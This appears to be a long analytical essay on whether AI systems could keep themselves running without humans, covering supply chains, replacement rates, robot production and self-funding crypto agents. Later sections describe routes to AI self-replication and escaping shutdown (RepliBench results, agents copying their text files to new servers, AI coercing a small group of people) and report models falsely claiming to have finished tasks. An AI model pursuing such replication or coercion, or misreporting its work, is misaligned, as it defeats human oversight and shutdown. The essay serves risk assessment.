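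So far, the evidence supports Cotra's view of AI reasoning and Lee's view of physical work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, but the repair of real machinery has not improved comparably. Even odds within ten years seem optimistic, because physical handling would have to improve about as fast as reasoning has. But Lee's figure of less than 10% within 20 years looks too low, because AIs that can do more of the engineering could speed up the development of robots, which people had to do by themselves in all his examples.

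### How many people does it still need?

A forecast of full self-sufficiency doesn't show how close a system is to it today. Cotra therefore proposes tracking the number of people the AIs still need. She guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions, and Lee agreed. Nobody has made the detailed supply-chain map needed to check this guess, and Cotra would like someone to make one.

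The number of people an AI needs affects how it could get their help. An AI that needed tens of millions would need the cooperation of much of an industrial society, but one that needed only a few thousand, or a few hundred, might be able to rely on coercing a small group or finding willing defectors. An AI could need this few people long before it achieved control closure.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people could do the work that robots can't. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with perhaps only thousands of people filling the gaps. Lee doesn't think thousands could be enough, because the gaps are in too many places. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work that its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. Other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. Lee isn't sure whether the total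 would be in the millions, or tens or hundreds of millions.

The number of people implied by Lee's argument depends on how many sites need someone on duty around the clock. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five workers. If the AIs depended on 3,000 such sites, they would need 15,000 people, even if most of them had little to do. To need ten million people for this reason alone, they would have to depend on two million such sites. They would need fewer people if some sites could wait for a travelling crew, which could look after dozens of mines if each had enough ore in stock to stop for a week.

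Lee is therefore probably right that a few thousand people could not sustain anything like today's supply chain, but he hasn't shown that it would take millions. The number of people depends on how many separate sites the AIs need, and AIs that chose simpler hardware would need fewer sites.

### Specialists and people with earpieces

Cotra also asked Lee about a population of AIs sustained by a thousand unskilled people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AIs told them. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people and hoped they wouldn't tolerate this, but he agreed that an AI could direct a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost.

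Such people supply only physical labor. The AI must already be able to make the decisions and have the know-how, including any that is hard to put into words. A specialist supplies both labor and know-how, so an AI that needs specialists fails two of the three checks.

The campus shows why a count should list them separately. At the rate of interruptions on Meta's training job, the campus would have about 19 a day. Suppose that each one needs a 90-minute visit, which is pessimistic because a restart often fixes the problem. Suppose also that two people must always be on site to deal with power and cooling, and that the campus occasionally needs 20 kinds of specialist, such as a high-voltage electrician, for 90 hours a year each. If a full-time worker does 1,800 hours a year, the count is:

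| Work on the campus | Full-time jobs | People | Could an untrained person do it under direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting servers and replacing parts | 6 | 6 | Usually |
| Attending to power and cooling | 10 | 10 | Often, if the AI monitors the equipment |
| Specialist repairs | 1 | 20 | Only if the AI has the specialist's know-how |
| Total | 17 | 36 | |

The specialists do one-seventeenth of the work but make up more than half of the people. Counting jobs would therefore understate how much the campus depends on the specialists.

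The specialists are also harder to replace. If each of the 20 independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to help, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 12%. The other 16 workers could be almost anyone. If only one person in 100 was willing, the AI could expect to find 16 by asking 1,600 people. If it learned enough to talk one untrained person through all the specialist repairs, it would need 17 people in total and could replace any of them.

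These numbers cover only a campus that still has power and spare parts. To replace its chips, the campus also needs the people who run a chip plant and all its suppliers. The count should be the smallest crew that could keep the plant working, however few chips the campus wanted, rather than the campus's share of the plant's labor. The campus's yearly order would occupy an EUV machine for about ten hours, or 0.1% of the year. In a plant with 1,000 workers, that share comes to about one person, who could not run the plant alone.

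## Can the system replace itself as fast as it wears out?

A system can make, power and direct everything it needs and still die out, because its parts fail faster than it makes new ones. It then lacks throughput closure. If the campus had its own chip plant but made only 100 accelerators a year, far fewer than the 3,300 it needs at a 5% failure rate, the stock would shrink until only 100 failed each year. That happens when

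stock = yearly output / yearly failure rate = 100 / 0.05 = 2,000.

A campus that could manage with 2,000 accelerators would keep running as long as the chip plant kept working, but the plant wears out too. If the system replaces the plant's machines too slowly, output falls below 100 accelerators a year and the stock keeps shrinking. A replacement test therefore has to cover the machines that make the parts and the machines that make those machines.

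### A machine that makes its own weight in chips

The simplest way to measure speed is to divide a machine's mass by the mass of what it makes each day. The chip-making machine weighs 35,000 times as much as a chip and makes one chip a minute, which is how Freitas and Merkle got their figure of 24 days.

This assumes that a single chip weighs a few ounces. A 3.5-tonne machine, for example, would have to make 100-gram chips. If the chips weighed 13 grams, like the package in an A100, the machine would take 187 days.

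The bigger problem is that chips make up very little of the machine. Freitas and Merkle write that it contains only a few ounces of them, so by their figures it could make all the chips for a copy of itself in about a minute. But it could never make the frame, lenses, pumps or motors.

### Counting every industry at once

Economists can include the rest of the work by using an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other industry. The column for steel, for example, shows how much ore, coal and electricity go into a dollar's worth of steel. If analysts also know how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, they can calculate the fastest rate at which the whole economy could grow by reinvesting everything it makes. This is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who also worked out the logic of self-copying machines.

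For every good, the economy's output has to cover three uses:

output ≥ materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + equipment for growth

or, in symbols,

**x** ≥ *A***x** + *D***x** + *gB***x**.

Here **x** lists each industry's yearly output. For each unit of output, *A* gives the materials used up, *B* gives the equipment and buildings required, and *D* gives the part of that equipment and those buildings that wears out each year. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest *g* for which some mix of industries satisfies the inequality for every good. Because *g* measures growth after replacing what wears out, a system can maintain itself if the largest *g* is zero or more. If it is negative, the system will shrink whatever the mix of industries.

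A simple example is an economy with two industries, a metalworks and a machine shop, and 400 tons of machines. Making a ton of metal a year takes 3 tons of machines, and turning that metal into new machines takes 1 ton. The economy produces the most new machines with 300 tons of machines in the metalworks and 100 tons in the machine shop. Each year it then makes 100 tons of metal and turns it into 100 tons of new machines.

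| Machines that wear out each year | Replacements needed | New machines left over | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 tons | 60 tons | 15% |
| 25% | 100 tons | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 120 tons | −20 tons | −5% |

The inequality gives the same result. Making *x* tons of machines a year takes 4*x* tons of machines in total, so at 10% wear

*x* ≥ (0.10 + *g*) × 4*x*, and therefore *g* ≤ 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15.

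If 30% of its machines wear out each year, the economy shrinks even though it makes every one of its parts. Three-quarters of the machines make metal. The rest are in the machine shop, which makes its own weight in machines each year. The economy therefore replaces only 25% of its machines a year, a shortfall that would not show up if the machine shop were assessed alone.

How the machines are split between the two industries also matters. If each industry had 200 tons of machines, the metalworks would supply only 67 tons of metal, and the machine shop would be idle most of the time. At 20% wear, the economy would need 80 tons of replacements a year but make only 67, even though the best split would let it grow by 5%. It could recover by putting all its new machines in the metalworks, but it would shrink for about two years first.

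### The American economy without workers

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, did this calculation for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series on the forum LessWrong. He used tables from 2017 that divide the economy into 398 sectors. He assumed that robots and AI had replaced all the workers, that technology otherwise stayed the same, and that the economy already had the best mix of industries and reinvested everything it made.

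In Binder's central estimate, a robot body costs $30,000, works almost around the clock and replaces about four people. A server with eight accelerators costs $425,000, including its share of the data center, and replaces about 130 people. The server estimate assumes that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, but the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. The robot price is also uncertain because it is a guess at the cost under mass production. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

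| What the calculation includes | Growth rate, current hours | Doubling time | Growth rate, around the clock | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, equipment and buildings | 0.61 a year | 1.1 years | 0.85 a year | 0.8 years |
| Also robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Also mining that needs twice as much equipment | 0.51 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Also construction delays | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 |

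Running around the clock here still includes maintenance stops. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the second row's rates would fall to 0.33 and 0.46, and the economy would still double in about two years at current hours. Binder got similar results from coarser tables for other rich countries, where free labor gave an average rate of 0.54. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) also estimate that fully automated physical infrastructure could copy itself about once a year. Binder thanks Davidson for comments, so the two estimates may not be fully independent.

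Maintaining an economy is much easier than growing it this fast. If equipment and buildings wear out at an average of 10% a year, an economy that grows at 0.45 a year after wear must make new ones at about 0.55 a year. Wear could be five times as fast before growth stopped. On Binder's figures, an industrial economy whose machines can do all the work would easily pass the replacement test.

But the calculation assumes control closure, so it cannot show whether AI systems could run mines and factories without people. Binder acknowledges this and describes economists' usual forecast of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation won't happen. He expects advanced AI to solve the robots' remaining problems with dexterity and intelligence, and much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about whether it will.

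The same tables show that looking at one machine or industry at a time is misleading. In Part 4 of the series, Binder calculates each sector's payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including all indirect inputs. With current energy sources, the payback time is about 18 days for iron and steel, 29 days for machine tools, and 41 days for oil and gas extraction, the slowest sector he lists. Under the same assumptions, the whole economy's maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year, equivalent to a payback time of about ten months. The economy takes far longer to copy itself than its slowest sector does because every sector needs the others' output.

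### Waiting for factories

A half-built factory ties up steel and machines without producing anything. In Part 3, Binder explains the effect with a model of an economy that has only one industry. Suppose that each unit of equipment makes *a* units of new equipment a year, that a fraction *d* wears out each year, and that new equipment starts working after a delay of *L* years. With wear added to Binder's model, the growth rate *g* satisfies

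*g* + *d* = *a*e^(−*gL*).

If *a* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1, the economy grows at 0.40 a year with no delay, 0.28 with a one-year delay and 0.22 with a two-year delay. A delay reduces growth more in a faster-growing economy, because the economy has grown more by the time the factory opens.

At zero growth, however, the exponential equals 1 and the delay drops out of the equation. The economy can maintain itself if *a* is at least *d*, whether its factories take a month or ten years to build. Delays slow growth but don't stop a system that is already replacing its parts from continuing to do so.

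A system that still has to build its first factory must keep running until the factory starts producing. At a 5% annual failure rate, the campus would lose about 10% of its accelerators during a two-year delay, which it could probably tolerate. If its only transformer failed in that time, the campus would shut down.

Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment across the whole economy. He points out that this delay is about half the construction time, because builders install the last materials just before a factory opens. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment would reduce the around-the-clock growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, before counting any extra mining costs.

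Part 3 gives each sector its own delay, including extra time to get a chip plant working and a 90-day production cycle for advanced wafers, and the result barely changes. Binder deliberately leaves out order backlogs, such as the waits of several years for turbines and transformers, because they reflect the length of the queue rather than the time it takes to build a turbine or transformer. This is reasonable for an economy that has had time to expand its turbine factories, but an AI that lost its suppliers tomorrow would start with the existing factories, which already have these backlogs.

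It would also start with the wrong mix of industries. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% in the United States today. Part 2 models the change with a 71-sector version of the tables, keeping people's consumption at its current level. Energy output takes 4.3 years to double at current operating hours, or 2.4 years if everything runs around the clock. Realistic construction delays raise the second figure to about four years. The next doubling is much quicker because by then the economy has most of the machinery it needs.

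The number of robots in this model starts near zero and passes 20 million around the fourth year. If everyone died on the first day, the AIs would no longer have to supply people with food and housing, but they would have almost no robots to do the work. They could therefore fail the replacement test, even though the finished economy could replace itself many times faster than it wears out.

### Ore, oil and sunlight

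A growing economy also has to dig deeper and use worse ore. The ore that copper miners dug was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that metal mines would need one and a half to three times as much equipment over the first several doublings, which would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

Oil is a more serious limit. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and Binder calculates that building an economy five times today's size would use more than the remaining half. If oil and gas extraction needed ten times as much equipment, the around-the-clock rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.41.

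These limits matter less to a system that only maintains itself. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy of constant size could get much of its copper by recycling worn-out machines. It can't recycle the oil it burns, so it would eventually have to switch to another energy source.

Using costs projected for 2030, Binder estimates a growth rate of 0.50 a year for an economy that runs entirely on nuclear power and 0.45 for one that uses solar panels with four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is probably too high, because four hours of storage would not power the campus through a 14-hour winter night. Either way, the rate is well above zero, so a clean energy supply would slow growth but not prevent maintenance.

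Growing quickly and lasting a long time also require different equipment. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years is a negligible part of the total for almost all its life, so Part 3 recommends cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Binder estimates that this and other changes could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. The AI model Claude estimated how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be, without measurements to support its figures. Part 4 designs solar panels to last only one year. An AI that depended on such panels would lose all power within about a year if its panel factory broke down, whereas one with today's panels could have decades to repair the factory.

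### Chips from abroad

Tables of American industries include purchases of chips, the hardest part of the supply chain, even though the United States buys many of them from other countries. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the tables, counts imported goods in the amounts that industries buy and subtracts imports in a separate column, so a computer maker's purchases include foreign chips.

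But Binder sets trade to zero. Dietzenbacher, Albino and Kühtz explain in *The Fallacy of Using US-Type Input-Output Tables* that this replaces every imported input with a domestic one. They call the assumption highly implausible for ordinary economic forecasts, since a country that produces more usually imports more, but accept that it may suit cases where imports are not allowed to grow. Closure is such a case, because a closed system has to make everything itself.

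In Binder's model, the extra chips are made by the methods of American chip plants, and any foreign machinery by the methods of American machinery factories. But no American factory makes EUV lithography machines, which only ASML produces. The equipment data are also coarser than the rest. They cover only about 70 industries, so each of the 398 sectors is given the average for its broader industry. A chip plant therefore appears to need no more equipment per dollar of output than electronics manufacturing in general, which probably understates what chips require. Part 2 instead keeps today's imports and assumes everything beyond them is made at home, but it uses even broader sectors.

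Critics of the series argue that chips could hold back the whole economy because chipmaking is complicated, has long lead times, and may not expand quickly with extra spending. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the economy's physical capital to do this, even with pessimistic assumptions about their cost. A sector with long lead times can also compensate by expanding production.

The arithmetic supports his claim about lead times. Suppose that chipmaking accounts for 1% of the economy's equipment and that new capacity takes three years to build. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, the delay multiplies the equipment the economy must commit to chipmaking by e^(0.59 × 3), or about six. Chipmaking would then take up about 6% of the economy's equipment, which would be a manageable burden.

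But a sector's small share of costs doesn't show that it can expand. A chip plant can't run without helium, even though the helium costs little compared with the chips. Binder acknowledges that he might be missing a chip bottleneck hidden within a larger sector. In Part 4, he writes that robots and silicon chips could plausibly limit growth more than energy does, and that they are harder to analyse from first principles.

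Part of the disagreement is about how much AI can do. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* considers AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. People would still have to do the physical work. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt find that a shortage of skilled people will limit chip manufacturing over the next decade, although they think a significant expansion is plausible. Binder assumes that machines can do all the work, in which case neither limit would apply. The objection is therefore strong before full automation and weaker afterwards.

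Limits on how fast chip production can grow matter less for maintenance than for expansion. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, the chip industry has to make only one new accelerator a year for every 20 in use. An industry that could never double its output in a year might easily manage that.

### How fast people could build robots

Binder's economy needs tens of millions of robots within a few years, and people would have to build the first ones. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many robots the world makes now and how quickly output is growing.

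| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The growth in humanoids is the least reliable of these trends. Output started from almost nothing, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

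Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual jobs. They looked at earlier surges in demand, such as those for tanks in the Second World War and drones during the war in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the annual growth multiplier for output became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. A similar surge would cut the doubling time for arms, wheeled robots and drones to 10–16 months.

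New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into the force that moves a joint. The world's entire output of these reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

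If the surge began at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year worldwide would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. They assume human engineers and factory workers do the work, and mostly set aside robots building robots. Their estimates therefore show how quickly people could give an AI a workforce, but are little help in judging how quickly that workforce could replace itself.

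### How long each robot lasts

The number of robots in use depends on how long they last as well as how many the factories make. Once production is steady,

robots in use = robots made per year × average life in years.

Making 10 million humanoids a year would sustain a population of 100 million if each lasted ten years, 10 million if each lasted a year, and about 190,000 if each lasted a week. Doubling their lifespan would increase the population as much as doubling production.

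This is why Lee doubts that production figures alone can settle the question. In their joint interview, Cotra asked whether forecasters should simply extend the trend if robot bodies were as good as human ones and output doubled every year. From 16,000 a year, annual doubling would reach 10 million in a little over nine years. Lee agreed that manufacturers' costs fall fairly predictably as output grows, but said durability and repair are much harder to predict. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot that matches a human body to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair.

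By Binder's figures, a robot has to last at least about six weeks to cover its own cost. It costs $30,000 and replaces four workers paid $70,000 each, saving $280,000 a year in wages. If it lasts a year, replacing it costs about 11% of those wages. If it lasts a month, replacements cost 1.3 times the wages, and if it lasts a week, more than five times. At $300,000, closer to today's prices, the robot would have to last more than a year.

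Repairs change the calculation, since a worn elbow motor costs much less to replace than a whole robot. The $30,000 robot does about $5,400 worth of work a week, so even weekly repairs would be worthwhile if each cost less than that. Without people, the limit on repairs would be the robots' own labor instead of wages.

Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoid bodies could get by with robots that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. Replacing every broken robot would take 52,000 new ones a year, more than three times the number made worldwide in 2025. Lee is therefore right that durability could be the limiting factor, but the robots would not need to last for decades like a human body. A cheap robot that lasted a year would probably be good enough, provided that other robots could build its replacement.

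## Why the test fails for systems that rent compute and buy services

An AI agent can run for months on rented chips. The rent also pays for the building, the electricity and the technicians, so the provider is responsible for fixing a failed transformer. Such an agent would keep running even though it failed the checks for matter, energy and control from its first day.

### An agent with a wallet

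In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen was promoting Automaton, a free program for running an AI agent that pays its own costs. His project, Conway Research, advertises it as the first AI that can earn its own existence. According to Conway Research's *Automaton*, the program first creates a crypto wallet, then follows an opening instruction from whoever launched it. In each cycle, a language model receives the agent's history and current balance, chooses an action, such as running a command, and receives the result.

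The agent mainly buys time on servers, web domains and inference, which means having a model produce its next decision. It pays in stablecoins, crypto tokens whose issuers promise to exchange them for dollars. Its behavior depends on its balance:

| Balance | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses a leading model and runs its scheduled checks often |
| Low | Switches to a cheaper model and drops tasks it can do without |
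| Critical | Uses as little inference as possible and looks for any income |
| Zero | Stops |

An agent with money to spare can rent another server, start a second agent there and put money in its wallet.

The seller is Conway Cloud, which the same project runs. An anonymous post, OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, says that anyone can copy the agent's code, but that its model access, payments and servers all go through Conway's closed platform. That fits Conway Research's description, which includes a note from Wen about buying more servers to house more agents. Most of the models on offer come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so an agent that Conway Research calls "sovereign" depends on a single seller that itself depends on other companies.

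Automaton removes the person who approves each payment, but not the people who run the servers. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* reports that Conway Cloud claims to sell computing power to agents without requiring an account or identity check, but that nobody had yet verified whether it could do so at scale. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, objected that running agents with less human feedback was a step in the wrong direction.

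### Do the agents cover their costs?

TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports that Wen said in an interview that thousands of the agents were already running. He said he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his own credit cards. He was vague about which ways of earning money worked, saying that traders don't reveal their methods either. That may be true, but he described a large number of agents spending his money. Automaton includes a command for adding funds, so an agent that is still running hasn't necessarily earned anything.

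Most of the published accounts are discouraging. In *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, samiopenlife published an agent's ledger, which shows costs of about $30 a day and total income of $50, about 2% of what the agent spent. All five of the agent's ways of finding work or readers failed within 40 days. For example, one platform suspended its account, and a marketplace for agents rejected every bid.

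agenthustler, in *My AI Agent Finally Made Money*, reports a first income of $6.74 in April 2026, after 41 days and more than 200 runs. The smallest server from prim.sh, which rents computing power to agents, costs $0.007 an hour, or $6.89 for 41 days. The income would not quite have covered that, even before paying for inference.

Tiphis, in *Surviving as an AI Agent*, describes an agent with $7.61 left after more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. The post lists four "viable" ways of earning money, doesn't report income from any of them, and ends by asking for tips. The agent had started 371 short-lived worker agents, none of which was still running. Build or Die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 more agents that have stopped, most of them because their deposits ran out. A list of failures can't show how many other agents succeeded.

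Some agents earn money from strangers. FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker* reports that in September 2026 an agent claimed a $100 prize that the physicist Garrett Lisi had offered in 2007 to anyone who found sign errors in his online notes. In the same month, *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) described buying an article from an agent on iLands, a platform whose agents take commissions. The agent said it costs between a few hundred and a few thousand credits a day to run, at about 1,000 credits to the dollar. At 2,000 credits a day, $8 would keep it running for four days. When its balance runs out, it stops running until someone adds more credits.

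*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher figure from a LinkedIn post, about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 automatically written blog posts, but still finds little evidence that agents can support themselves for long. Part of its case is out of date because it relies on the first Remote Labor Index results, which newer agents have far surpassed. But an agent that does better work still has to find customers and keep its accounts open, which is where the agent with the 79-day ledger failed.

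The longest-running experiment may be Spore.fun, which launched in 2024. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) reports that Spore.fun's agents issue crypto tokens to pay their costs and create successors, and that some have survived while others have died out. Qu and colleagues warn that most projects of this kind depend on selling novelty tokens, so a change in a platform's rules could end their income. None of these accounts shows an agent covering its costs for long, though some may well be doing so unreported.

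### Two ways to get the score wrong

Automaton is easy to score, and it fails on matter, energy and control. It makes no parts and generates no power. It has its own instructions, memory and tools, but it relies on a model running on someone else's chips to make its decisions, and it usually has no way to get a copy of that model. In its dependence on outside control, it resembles a machine in Freitas and Merkle's broadcast architecture.

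Under this strict scoring, an agent with $5 and an agent with $5 million both get three fails. At a running cost of $25 a day, $5 would last about five hours, while $5 million would last more than 500 years if prices didn't change and suppliers kept selling to the agent. The score therefore greatly understates how long a rich agent could last.

The closure test also gives the wrong result for ordinary firms. It would class ASML and Ford as unable to sustain themselves because they depend on outside suppliers, but both have lasted for decades.

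Counting anything the system can buy would not fix this, because the test would then show only whether the system had money, which an analyst could learn more easily from its balance. Automaton would have matter closure because it can rent a server, energy closure because the rent covers the electricity, and control closure because it can pay for inference. The bakery, the data center campus and a retired person with savings would also pass, with the same result as a factory that could sustain itself alone on the Moon.

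Either mistake could lead to a bad decision. A regulator who scored Automaton strictly might leave it alone, expecting it to stop by itself, while one who counted its purchases toward closure might conclude that nobody could stop it, even though its host could switch it off the same day.

### Why money is not a fourth dimension

Adding financial closure to matter, energy and control closure would not solve the problem, because money is a claim on what other people produce and is worth nothing once they stop. The system can buy electricity only if someone with a generator will sell it, whereas a solar panel keeps producing electricity after its manufacturer goes bankrupt.

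Money also can't increase what a whole economy can make. Suppose the two-industry economy described earlier is shrinking because its machines wear out too fast. Giving each factory a billion dollars would not slow the decline, because there would be no one outside the economy to buy machines from.

The value of money to an AI therefore depends on which loss the AI has to survive. If ordinary trade continues, money can buy almost anything the system lacks. If people refuse to deal with the system, it can buy only from those who don't know they are selling to it or don't care. If everyone dies, no issuer remains to redeem a stablecoin, and the computers that record who owns it soon stop working. Other AI systems might still accept payment, but only if they could keep producing things without people, and their production would then be sustaining the buyer.

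Money can still make an AI system more independent if the system spends it in time on assets such as servers. Once the system owns a server, the analyst can count that server as part of its hardware stock. Until then, the money only indicates what the system might be able to buy. Counting both the money and the server bought with it would count the same resource twice.

### How long the balance lasts

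Money does need its own calculation, because it determines how long an agent can run while people are still willing to sell. Qu and colleagues define an agent as self-funding when

expected income ≥ inference + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts,

with everything measured over the same period. Suppose an agent like Automaton has these hourly costs:

- $0.036 for a server with two processors and 4 GB of memory, at prim.sh's price
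- $1.00 for inference, about what Qu and colleagues report as the hourly cost of running an agent on MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model
- $0.014 for everything else

The total is $1.05 an hour, or $25.20 a day, which is close to the $30 a day in the ledger above. If the agent starts with a reserve of $500, then

days left = reserve / (daily cost − daily income).

| Income per day | Loss per day | Days left |
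|---|---|---|
| $0 | $25.20 | 20 |
| $0.63, the ledger's average | $24.57 | 20 |
| $10 | $15.20 | 33 |
| $20 | $5.20 | 96 |
| $25.20 | $0 | No limit from money |

Inference makes up 95% of the cost, so the agent can last much longer by spending less on it. Tiphis reports that switching to a smaller model cut the cost of inference by about 90%. The same cut here would reduce the total to $3.60 a day, and the $500 would last 139 days with no income. However, a weaker model might earn less.

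Breaking even on average isn't enough, because income is irregular. Suppose the agent earns $252 per job and jobs arrive at random, on average once every ten days, so that its average income exactly matches its costs. There is about a 14% chance that no job arrives in the first 20 days, in which case the reserve runs out. Even if the agent gets through that period, a long enough shortage of jobs will eventually empty the wallet unless it earns more than it spends on average.

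It needs to earn more still to fund a copy. If the copy starts with enough money for *h* days, and the parent saves up for it over *D* days without touching its own reserve, then

daily income needed = daily cost × (1 + *h*/*D*).

Funding a copy for 30 days costs $756. To save that in 90 days, the parent must earn $33.60 a day, a third more than its own costs. If half of all copies run out of money before they earn anything, each successful copy costs twice as much, and the parent needs $42 a day. The copies may also compete with their parent for the same jobs.

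The essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes a more successful agent that starts with $50, earns $40 from a programming job that costs it $30, and copies itself once its balance passes $150. At a profit of $10 a job, that would take 11 jobs. But if one client in four didn't pay, the average income per job would fall to $30, leaving no profit. If clients accepted only 41.3% of its work, the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index, it would have to charge about $73 a job to break even. The essay presents the story as an illustration, and its author thinks agents could not yet survive alone.

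Making copies can protect an agent against the loss of a server. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent with plenty of money still stops if its host shuts it down, but a family of copies can persist if new ones start faster than hosts remove old ones. This works like the replacement test, with shutdowns instead of wear. If a group of ten copies loses one each week, along with its money, the group must spend $756 a week to replace it. That adds $10.80 to each copy's daily costs, which is affordable for an agent earning $36 a day. But the calculation assumes that shutdowns happen one at a time, and if all ten copies rent from the same company, it can shut them all down at once.

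### Hiring people

An agent without robots can also pay for human labor. Qu and colleagues describe RentaHuman, a platform where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. They worry that agents could use hired workers to keep themselves running and growing, and to help with crimes.

Our agent could not afford much human help, since two hours at $40 an hour would cost as much as running it for three days. But a large AI system could easily afford the labor it needed. The 17 full-time jobs on the campus would cost about $1.2 million a year at $70,000 each, while the 876,000 MWh of electricity its servers use each year would cost about $53 million at $60 per MWh. As long as people were willing to work for the system, a shortage of robot hands would add very little to its costs.

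Hired workers are a purchased input, like server time, and the system loses them if they refuse to work, so they don't give it control closure even if it directs everything they do. They also make it harder to use the number of people an AI needs as a measure of how exposed it is. An electrician fixing a transformer for an ordinary company may have no idea that an AI is paying for the work, and no reason to stop. Automaton doesn't hire such people, but it depends on many of them and helps pay their wages through its rent.

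### What RepliBench measured

Researchers have tested some of the skills an agent would need to keep itself going this way. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, in which Black, Stickland and colleagues tested whether AI agents could copy themselves without help. They divided the problem into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, setting up a working copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tried them on five leading models, simulating outside services such as cloud providers and payment companies wherever possible.

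The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. This standard is generous because, if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will get at least one success in ten attempts about half the time. Allowing ten attempts makes sense for detecting an ability early, but an agent that must pay for its compute by a deadline may not get that many.

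The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a server of the right size or sending a crypto payment. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at passing an identity check and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Some also claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started, or refused to continue after noticing that the setting was a simulation, so the scores may have understated what the models could do.

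The models improved quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that on 11 of the 20 task families, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models passed 60% by summer 2025. The models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves to new machines and staying there. The tests included no model released in 2026, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

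RepliBench tested each skill separately, so AISI could learn more from a failure than from a success. A model that can't do one of the necessary steps probably can't replicate, but a model that can do each of four steps 60% of the time would complete all four only about 13% of the time, if its chances at each step were independent. AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without being told. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes laboratory studies in 2026 in which agents ran on machines that nobody had rented to them.

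### Agents that never hold their own weights

An agent that buys inference can skip one of RepliBench's four parts, because it doesn't need a copy of any weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, argues that such agents could spread sooner than models that copy themselves. Its main example is OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents. One OpenClaw agent differs from another in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, that describe the agent's personality and instructions. The rest of the program is free to download, and a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI supplies the model.

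To copy itself, the agent only has to put its text files on another server, install OpenClaw and start it. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, or 20 million times as much space as the text files. Over a connection of 10 megabits per second, the weights would take more than nine days to send, and the text files a small fraction of a second.

Renting compute and buying services is convenient for the agent, but it makes the agent depend on more suppliers. The essay lists several ways to stop it: hosting companies can shut down its servers, model providers can refuse its requests, payment services can cut off its money, and defenders can exploit security flaws in its software. All of these have limits. For example, if a model provider refuses its requests, the agent can switch to another company's model or to an open-weight model that no single company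 controls.

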